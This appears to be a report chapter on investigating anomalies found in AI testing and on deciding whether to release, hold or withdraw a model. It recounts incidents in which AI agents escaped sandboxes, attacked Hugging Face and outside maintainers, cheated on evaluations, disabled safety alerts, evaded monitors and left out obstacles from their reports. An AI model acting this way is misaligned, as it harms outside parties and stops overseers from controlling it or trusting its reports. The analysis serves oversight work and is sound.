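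Divided responsibility fits those later decisions better than deadline pressure does. One team saw the internet access in May, the on-call staff saw the message board in June, and leaders dealt with the compromised service in July. No one appears to have connected these events, which could also have happened at a company without deadlines.

Outsiders who reported security flaws to OpenAI had similar trouble. Patrick Wardle, of the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation, told The New York Times that a report about private ChatGPT conversations stalled until he contacted friends at the company. No model launch depended on that report, which suggests that OpenAI was slow to pass warnings to the right people even when stopping a test wasn't an issue. David Robinson cites the breach as an example of OpenAI's reactive culture, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s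 safety culture is broken*. A company with such a culture would also have less reason to decide beforehand who should hear about a problem.

The attack's novelty also made the warnings harder to interpret. OpenAI describes the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack that nobody had authorised. Its responders were used to human intruders and broken software, and agents leaving each other notes fit neither category. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped testing and attacked outside systems without the companies noticing, so OpenAI was not unusually bad at spotting such attacks. But novelty became a weaker excuse with each warning. By 5 July, staff had seen agents get online, coordinate and take over a service.

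These explanations would be easier to weigh if OpenAI published what its staff were thinking. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning from employees. The independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, doesn't provide it either, because OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. That period begins on the day testing resumed, when all the early decisions had already been made.

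OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing why its processes had missed the early signals, but it does not appear to have published any findings. A useful review would establish whether the team in May told anyone, and whether the on-call staff in June believed they had the authority to stop a run. If they thought they needed permission from someone who wanted to keep a launch on schedule, the schedule would have played a larger part than the public evidence now suggests.

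### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement-learning training or in tests. The monitors check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get past security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour.

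OpenAI is also writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. Its examples include trying to get past a boundary and coordinating with other agents without permission, both of which the internal team saw in late May. It says it will specify which teams have to respond, who can pause a run, who tells affected outsiders and who approves a restart. These rules address divided responsibility more directly than they address deadlines, though a tester with clear authority to stop a run can also more easily resist a manager who wants to keep going.

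When staff are paged about a severe alert, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the responders confirmed that the alert was real but judged that it wasn't serious enough to stop. Under the new rule, confirming the alert would have been a reason to pause if it counted as severe.

If the rule had applied to the 19 July alert, staff could have received a severe page at 12:03 and paused the tests at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. Pausing them might have been harder in practice, because the responders didn't immediately know which test had caused the alert. OpenAI is building tools to stop every run of a particular test or type of agent at once, which would help if staff can at least narrow down the source.

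OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the agents' early activity and paged the security team more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often described what they were doing in plain language. But OpenAI was partly testing the monitors on an incident it had used to improve them. A page also helps only if someone acts on it. The run continued after the June alert, which came two weeks before the breach and gave much more warning than the new monitors would have.

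The rule's other weak point is that the 30-minute limit applies only to alerts graded "severe". Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date could check a sample of the lower-grade alerts to see whether staff are grading them too low.

### The next alert, on 20 September

Less than four weeks after OpenAI described the new rules, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after that, according to Mediafax. This was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took a week to learn what its agents had done.

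Stopping the agent went less well. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the alert counted as severe, they were about two hours over the limit. A rule requiring staff to pause a run can fail when they think an automated system has already paused it, or that the system left it running because no pause was needed.

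OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitors had not given all of them the severity OpenAI expected. Sometimes an agent's requests had reached outside services, but its failure to get the information it wanted had counted as evidence that it hadn't got out. This is the near-miss mistake that Dillon and Tinsley described.

This time OpenAI paused all training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defences further. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face breach had not been enough. OpenAI also revised its procedures for stopping a run and decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised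 the agent's actions.

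## Finding the cause without retesting until the model passes

Stopping a test gives the testers time, but they still have to find out why the model behaved as it did. A model can act differently each time it attempts the same task, so a clean rerun may only mean that the behaviour did not come up this time. An ordinary software bug usually comes back when someone repeats the steps that caused it, so repairing whatever looks broken, rerunning the test and accepting the first clean result often works. With a launch approaching, testers may be tempted to do the same with a model.

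### Three explanations for a deleted log

Most anomalies come from a faulty test, a faulty environment, a tendency of the model, or a mixture of these. A test is faulty if its task, instructions or scoring don't measure what the testers intended. An environment is faulty if the machine, tools or permissions around the model don't work as they should. A tendency is something the model learned in training and will probably do in other settings too.

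| Explanation | How it could account for the deleted log | What the testers would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty test | The instructions include a vague line about cleaning up, and the agent did roughly what they asked | Deletions stop when the testers remove the line, and other models that get the line delete logs too |
| Faulty environment | A clean-up tool that should delete only temporary files also deletes logs | The agent's command looks harmless, and the log disappears when a person runs the same command |
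| Tendency of the model | Training rewarded the agent for tidy folders, or for hiding its mistakes | The agent deletes logs in new, correctly built tasks, and other models do so less often in the same tasks |

The environment is the quickest to check. The testers saved the transcript and a copy of the disk on day five, so they can rebuild the machine, run the agent's commands themselves and see what each one does.

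Recognising a tendency takes more runs, because the testers have to change one condition at a time and compare the results. Suppose they notice that the disk was 98% full. They give the agent the same task 100 times with a nearly full disk and 100 times with a half-empty one. It deletes the log in 12 of the runs with the nearly full disk and in none of the others, so they have found that a nearly full disk triggers the deletion.

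They still don't know whether the agent was making room or hiding something. To find out, they could keep the disk full and change only the contents of the log. In half the runs, the log would record a mistake the agent had made, and in the other half it would hold an equally long list of routine messages. An agent that only wanted space should delete both about equally often. Even if it did, the full disk would be only part of the explanation, since another agent might have stopped and asked for more space.

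### How AISI investigated Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran experiments of this kind after one of its tests went wrong. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. AISI had run the test 122 times with several models, and in 10 of them an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

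Mythos 5 had described its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If the test had misled it, AISI could attribute its behaviour mostly to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, checked whether it had been misled by changing the information the model had. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and then continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator generating its tools' responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

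After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. If a misunderstanding had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the model, so these results are strong evidence against the idea that the test had simply misled it.

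The researchers then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or fewer. The behaviour therefore didn't depend on one badly designed test. Its frequency also varied widely between models, as one would expect if it were a tendency of particular models.

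Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. For example, it often took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found was in favour of the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the model to continue its task.

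The researchers had good evidence of a tendency without knowing its root cause. They suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to confirm it. AISI (2026) published these findings on 23 October, 87 days after discovering the incident, which is about three times the length of the coding agent's whole test period.

### When the test really was broken

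Testers sometimes find a fault in a test and treat the anomaly as explained. The Hugging Face breach shows why this can be a mistake. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks in many attempts. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Each unsolved task was, on average, more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as each of the others.

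An unsolved task may just be very hard. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many of the agents that tried to cheat had impossible tasks, because nobody could break into the target software through the specified flaw. OpenAI considers the impossible tasks a significant factor in the incident, and the 93% figure supports this.

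A broken task explains why an agent could not succeed honestly, but not why it attacked another company instead of reporting that it was stuck. To explain that, OpenAI had to look at training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, although the site offered no way to do this. It gained full control of the machine, changed the time and also earned a reward. If OpenAI had only removed the impossible tasks from ExploitGym, it would still have had a model that had learned to break through obstacles.

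In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. That is good news for customers, but it suggests that the product setup suppresses the tendency rather than removing it.

AISI has seen a similar mixture of causes. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes a test that no model could solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. One model kept trying, ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. If AISI had discarded the run as invalid because of the setup error, it would have lost some of its most worrying evidence.

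All five models in that study cheated, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The GPT models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet for answers, while the Claude models got around sandbox restrictions. If faulty tests were the whole explanation, the models would probably have responded more alike. More capable models didn't clearly cheat more often, and AISI concluded that training techniques substantially shape the behaviour.

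Testers can throw out the score from a broken task, since it doesn't measure ability, and still keep the model's conduct as evidence. OpenAI addressed both the faulty setup and the agents' conduct in a smaller incident, in which agents working on a spreadsheet couldn't open one another's files and uploaded it to a public website instead. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI partly blamed a badly configured file system and repaired it, but also cut off live internet access during training.

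### How drug makers handle a failed test

A drug company with a batch ready to ship has similar reasons to hope that a bad test result was a mistake. US regulations require it to investigate any result outside the limits set for the drug, such as 89% of the stated dose in a tablet when the limits are 90% and 110%. The US Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), describes how the agency thinks companies should do this.

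Matthews (2022) traces the original guidance to a court case between the US government and Barr Laboratories, in which the FDA set out the right and wrong ways to handle such results. The FDA still cites the court's February 1993 opinion for the rule that a company should not use a statistical outlier test to discard a chemical test result.

The laboratory checks its own work first. The analyst keeps the original preparation, and a supervisor examines the raw data, the calculations and the instruments without assuming a cause. The laboratory can invalidate the result only if it finds and documents a specific error that could reasonably have caused that result.

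If they find no such error, the company's quality unit, which can reject a batch, leads a full investigation. It reviews how the factory made the batch, whether the same problem has happened before and whether other batches might share it. It may order retests, often by a second analyst, but the company should set the maximum number in advance and not change it after seeing the results. If the retests are inconclusive, the company has to reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. The investigation continues even if the company rejects the batch, because the same cause may have affected others.

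FDA inspectors have found companies that repeat a test until the batch passes and then disregard the failures, which the agency calls "testing into compliance". Averaging the results can have the same effect less openly. If the first test gives 89% and two retests give 90% and 91%, the average is 90%, which just passes, although the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they are so scattered that the test may be unreliable. In both cases, the FDA wants the quality unit to judge the individual results.

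A company can sometimes release a batch without explaining the bad result. In one of the FDA's examples, the first test gives 89.5%, seven retests all give between 98.8% and 99.1%, and a thorough investigation finds nothing wrong in the laboratory or the factory. The quality unit might then conclude that the first result did not reflect the batch. But it has to give that result full consideration and err on the side of caution.

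### What carries over to AI models

AI testers can copy much of this. They can keep the evidence until they have checked the measurement, dismiss a result only if they find a specific error, limit reruns in advance, and show every result to someone who is not responsible for the launch date. Instead of "other batches", they can check other checkpoints and other models that went through the same training. If the coding agent learned to delete logs during exercises that the company also used to train its customer-service agent, the customer-service agent may be deleting records too.

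Seven retests like these would be much less reassuring for the agent. Analysts take every portion of the drug from the same well-mixed preparation, so a batch that was really at 89.5% would give similar results again. The agent's runs are more like individual tablets, which can vary. If one tablet in 10,000 contains no drug, a tester who finds seven normal ones has learned almost nothing about how many are empty. The FDA rules out outlier tests when the aim is to measure variation within a product, because the odd value may be accurate.

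A drug company can also destroy a bad batch before anyone takes it and make another, but every customer of an AI company may use the same model. And unlike a tablet, a model may be able to detect that it is being tested.

### What a clean rerun is worth

Suppose the testers add an instruction not to delete files that the task doesn't mention, then run the agent 10,000 more times and see no deletions. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, they would get that result 37% of the time even if the instruction did nothing. By the 3/n rule, they need about 30,000 runs without a deletion to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. That would take 15 days, but the plan allows only ten for an investigation. If the instruction did nothing, there would be a 14% chance of seeing no deletions in ten days of runs.

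Testers need far fewer runs to check a repair once they know what triggers the behaviour. If the agent deletes the log in 12% of runs with a nearly full disk, and a repair has no effect, there is only a 4% chance of seeing no deletions in 25 such runs. The team can do 25 runs in under half an hour. The 12% estimate comes from only 100 runs, so the true rate could be as low as 7%, but even then 42 runs without a deletion would be enough. This should persuade a manager who thinks that investigating the cause only delays the launch, since the testers could check a repair in an hour instead of three weeks. They would still need ordinary runs as well, in case something other than a full disk can also trigger the behaviour.

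Retesting can also hide common failures. A model that fails a test 80% of the time has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three tries (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49) and an 89% chance in ten. This can happen without anyone meaning to cheat. One tester repairs a script and reruns the test, a colleague extends the time limit and reruns it, and there is a plausible reason not to count each failure. By launch day, the record may show one pass and several failures listed as technical problems.

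A limit on retests like the FDA's would help. Before testing, the team could agree to do at most three reruns and to send every result, including the first, to whoever decides on the launch. A run would count unless someone showed what had gone wrong with it, preferably before seeing the score. If the team found a fault in the test after the third rerun, it could repair the test and start again, but the old results would stay in the record with an explanation.

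### METR's questions for an investigation

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, METR published a post on how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a thorough investigation should answer these questions:

- Which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards?
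- How did the agent's reasoning change during the incident?
- Did it try to deceive people, or work with other copies of itself?
- Would it have done something worse in other circumstances?
- Did particular training runs reward the behaviour?
- Did the behaviour appear suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned fixes reliably remove the cause?

METR thinks this could take weeks or months, though a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. The coding agent's testers could probably answer the questions about models, conditions and reasoning from their saved evidence within a few days. Tracing the behaviour to training is harder. METR suggests using automatic classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper investigation, developers could run an ablation, training a model without part of the data to see how it behaves.

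The company might learn in a day or two that training had rewarded 300 runs in which the agent deleted a file nobody had mentioned. To show that those runs caused the behavior, it would have to train a version without them, which could easily take longer than the 20-day test period. The company may have to make its launch decision with only a reliable way to trigger the behavior and a repair that works on new examples.

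Knowing what an agent was trying to achieve can also change which fix is needed. OpenAI describes agents that went to Hugging Face to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had about 1,300 transcripts, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. If they are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

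No company could investigate every anomaly this thoroughly. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of incidents in September 2026. At four weeks each, 10,000 investigations would take one team about 770 years. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate only the worst in depth, which makes the severity grade given at triage even more important.

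Some causes may stay hidden anyway. OpenAI found 27 work summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted instructions that resembled jailbreaks, including one telling the next instance to ignore the developer's message. Mediafax reports that the company saw no obvious reward that would explain this.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, makes a clean rerun harder to interpret. A task that testers build to reproduce an anomaly can look more artificial than the original. If the coding agent finds a nearly full disk and a log of its own mistakes, it may guess that someone is checking whether it hides the mistakes, and leave the log alone for that reason.

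Järviniemi and colleagues compared Mythos 5 with Anthropic's later models, which attacked outsiders far less often. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later models considered this much more often. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

The December results give investigators more reason to worry. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour in a rerun is weak evidence of how such a model will behave elsewhere.

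A model that believes its surroundings are simulated can also look worse than it is, because it may do things that it would not do to real people. In 89% of runs across AISI's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and the researchers excluded it from their experiments on the original incident because they could not be confident in its results. But models can be wrong about what is real, as Mythos 5 was in July. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is a sensible rule for release tests, though it makes it easier for a suspicious model to fail an investigation than to pass one.

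The coding agent's testers could make the rerun more realistic by using real tasks with their original files and changing only the free disk space. They could also compare runs in which the agent's written reasoning mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't. If the agent never deletes the log when it mentions being tested but does so in 12% of the other runs, the overall rate would understate the danger to customers.

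That comparison depends on the agent writing down its suspicions. In AISI's study of cheating, some models wrote almost no reasoning for the step in question. Asking them afterwards didn't help much. Help Net Security reports that they identified what they had done wrong and called it wrong less than half the time.

### Letting the model repair its own test

Suppose on day 12 the testers want a script to go through the hidden copies of deleted files and flag any that the task didn't mention. With eight days left, using the coding agent may be the fastest way to get it written. If the agent has been hiding mistakes, it might sabotage the script. It could also repeat its original error without meaning to, since an agent that mistakes logs for temporary files would probably write a script that skips them.

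The more worrying possibility has some support. While working on two internal coding tasks, OpenAI's agents weakened and turned off alerts in a system meant to flag misbehaving models, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). In October 2026 the company did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" and was still assessing whether its models tended to avoid monitoring more widely.

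Investigators often have to use some AI. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The transcripts also needed checking, because agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of those examined, though only on a small scale. AISI ran its 100 simulated scenarios with Claude Opus 5, which was also one of the eight models under test. Repeating the scenarios with another company's model running them would show whether this affected the results.

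In the coding agent's case, a person or an unrelated model should write the script. If the team has no time for that, it can at least test the agent's script with planted faults. The testers delete logs in 60 runs, mix those runs with the others and count how many the script flags. If it flags all 60, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of deletions like those. They should choose the examples themselves, keep them away from the agent and finish the test before the reruns begin. If they learned on day 19 that the script had been skipping logs, they would have to go back through every hidden copy with one day left.

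## Deciding to release, hold or withdraw

Suppose the coding agent finishes its 20 days of testing with one deleted log in 40,000 runs and no agreed cause. Under the test plan, it needs nearly four more days of clean runs before it can launch. Those runs won't show why the agent deleted the log, and the time reserved for an investigation ran out on day 15. Somebody has to decide whether the company can sell the agent without knowing the cause.

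### Four choices on launch day

The company can release the agent as planned, release it to fewer users or with more safeguards, hold it, or abandon this version and train another.

A full release makes sense if the model would do little harm even under the worst remaining explanation, or if the company could undo the harm. Being able to withdraw the model is not enough, because withdrawal wouldn't restore deleted logs. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to writing down why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. For the coding agent, one such condition might be a second deletion of a file that the task didn't mention. Naming the condition in advance will make it harder for a manager to explain away a second deletion.

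A limited release works best with a safeguard that covers every explanation still open. If the company's software keeps a copy of each file the agent deletes, customers can recover their logs whether the agent was tidying up or hiding a mistake. An instruction to leave logs alone might stop the tidying, but an agent hiding a mistake could edit the log instead. Copies of deleted files wouldn't help with that unless the software also saved every version of an edited file.

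OpenAI used both kinds of limit for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability. It had come to that conclusion only the night before. It released the model on 3 September, first to customers in its Daybreak programme, with wider availability to follow, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI also began using tools to monitor all outside use of Astra for signs of misbehaviour, which its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says takes significant computing power.

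A hold is worthwhile if the team can name an experiment that would finish during the hold and could change the decision. Otherwise, the hold only delays the decision. The coding agent's testers, for example, might compare how often it deletes logs that record its mistakes with how often it deletes logs full of routine messages.

Abandoning a version makes most sense when the problem seems to come from training and the available repairs only suppress it. The company loses far less if it can keep the pretrained model and repeat the post-training than if it has to start again.

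### What a 15-day hold is worth

A rough calculation can show when a longer hold would pay. Suppose each day of delay costs the company $10 million in lost sales, so 15 days cost $150 million. The testers think there is a 10% chance that the agent has a real defect, meaning here that it has learned to hide its mistakes. They also think that 15 more days of investigation would have an 80% chance of catching the defect if it exists. The hold therefore has an 8% chance of preventing the harm that the defect would do after launch. If L is the size of that harm, holding pays when

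0.10 × 0.80 × L > $150 million,

which means that L has to exceed $1.875 billion.

L includes harm to everyone, but the company would pay for only part of it, through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. If the company pays for a fifth, and its leaders consider only its own money, they will hold the launch only when L exceeds $9.375 billion. If L is $4 billion, holding would avoid an average of $320 million of harm at a cost of $150 million. But the company would save only $64 million of that $320 million, so holding would leave it $86 million worse off.

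These thresholds are less precise than they look. The threshold for total harm is $18.75 billion if a tester puts the chance of a defect at 1%, but $625 million if the tester puts it at 30%, and one deleted log isn't enough evidence to tell which estimate is right. The 80% is also a guess unless the company has kept records of how past investigations turned out, and it should be lower if the agent can recognise a test. The $10 million may be wrong too, because some customers would buy the agent two weeks later.

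The harm is the hardest input to estimate because the average cost of a hidden mistake depends on rare cases that nobody has seen yet. Suppose customers give the agent a million tasks a day, it hides a mistake in one of every 1,000 tasks, and 100 days pass before anyone finds out. That makes 100,000 hidden mistakes, which would cost $1.875 billion at an average of $18,750 each. Most would probably cost almost nothing, but one that corrupted a hospital's bookings could cost millions.

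People can also bias the result without lying. The sales department has forecast the cost of a delay, but no department has forecast the harm, so in a meeting the harm will sound more speculative than the $150 million. It would help to have a different person estimate each input, as a range, before anyone combines them. If reasonable inputs can support either decision, as they do here, the calculation can't justify a launch, and the company should follow what it agreed before testing.

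The method is more useful for choosing the length of a hold. Suppose the quickest experiment takes one day and has a 30% chance of catching the defect if there is one. That day is worth its cost if the harm would exceed about $333 million. If the experiment finds nothing, a defect looks less likely, and the remaining 14 days of a 15-day hold would cost $140 million. They are worth that only if the harm would exceed about $2.7 billion. A company that expected a harm of $1 billion should therefore hold the launch for one day but not for 15. A manager who hears only about the 15-day hold may reject it without considering a one-day hold.

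### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's unusually frank account of a launch decision. The company had prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the results of its automatic tests generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

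Some of the expert testers who talk to each new version before launch said the behaviour of the new GPT-4o felt slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers working on related problems, but it had no launch test for sycophancy.

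OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's unease was enough reason to withhold an update with good scores, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering people, encouraging their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said the launch was "the wrong call".

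The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please people would score well on both. The expert testers were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI wanted, not just whether people enjoyed its replies, so their doubts were more independent evidence.

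The testers were right about this update, but OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about one that turned out to be fine. A company that held every launch over a vague worry would seldom launch anything, but a short hold would have caused little disruption here. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't planned to announce it, so no customers were waiting for a promised date. In a few days, the testers could have measured what felt "slightly off", for instance by showing both versions the same bad plans and recording how often each one approved.

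This is also close to the best case for releasing a model and watching what happens, since OpenAI noticed the problem within three days and could reverse the update in one day. Even so, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update led one in a million of them to do something rash, restoring the old version would not have helped those 500 people.

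OpenAI promised that its safety reviews would treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and hallucination (making things up) as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to stop releases. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It didn't settle how strong a tester's impression has to be to stop a launch, or who decides.

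### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI made the opposite decision about a much more prominent product, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, the company had planned to release the model in October 2026 and could have announced it at its developer conference on 29 September. The day before the conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

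Most of what outsiders know about the tests comes from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who spoke to The Wall Street Journal and sent a statement to other reporters. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a project without asking the user for permission and used external tools when it was unsafe to do so. The model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done, and was more deceptive than earlier models. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain telling reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

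The model had improved in one respect, because it was less likely than its predecessors to be "lazy" and give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and getting it to persist. The Hugging Face breach suggested that rewarding an agent for getting past obstacles can also teach it to ignore permissions. If that happened here, the improvement and the failure may have the same cause. OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and to reward better behaviour in later training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so some of the work behind the cancelled version would still be used.

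The press reports contain no scores, so it isn't clear how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set a numerical threshold before testing began. They also don't mention who made the decision or whether anyone argued against it.

OpenAI gave up a lot when it scrapped Astra 6.1. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). Jackson expected people to dismiss the announcement as a way of attracting interest, but thinks the fears behind it are genuine and adds that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, so it still had a new model to sell. A company whose current product was falling behind would find the same decision much harder.

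The cancellation shows that OpenAI was willing to block a major launch over deception and overstepping, as it had promised in 2025. It is weaker evidence that the company would now stop a launch because testers felt uneasy. In September 2026 OpenAI had tests for these faults and the model did badly on them, whereas in April 2025 nobody had measured the fault. An anomaly such as the deleted log is more like the April 2025 case, because the scores are good but nobody can yet interpret what was observed.

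### How OpenAI cleared GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling its predecessor. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, includes a section headed "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment tests, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work.

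That is surprising, because poor reporting to users was one of the two reasons Jain gave for cancelling GPT-6.1. The cancelled model may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have decided that its other safeguards made up for the omissions. A comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't show which, and the scores for GPT-6.1 are needed to tell whether OpenAI fixed the fault.

GPT-6 Astra's own test results also made it a questionable standard for a new model. On the day of the cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute published results from simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because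 it suspected a simulation. Still, a company that clears each model by showing that it behaves about as well as the last one never has to decide whether the last one behaved well enough.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, since tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. This seems right about the test scores, and it matters more because OpenAI relied partly on wider monitoring to make the release acceptable. Mowshowitz accepts that monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions can probably still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

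OpenAI had introduced safety reviews since the Hugging Face breach. For the release, it also strengthened containment of models during training and testing, and adjusted what the model refuses after finding that the model resisted jailbreaks less well. It planned to offer the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group.

Commercial pressure was high that week. Anthropic was about to list its shares, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Nothing published shows that this pressure affected the decision, and OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 the day before its own conference, when the pressure to launch something was also high.

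### Who can block a launch

The person responsible for the launch date shouldn't make these decisions alone. If the coding agent launches late, that person has to explain a $150 million loss. If it launches on time and hides mistakes, most of the harm falls on customers, months later, and whoever approved the launch may never face any consequences. Even an honest manager in that position will tend to find the innocent explanation more convincing. NASA's managers were in much the same position when they reclassified the foam loss.

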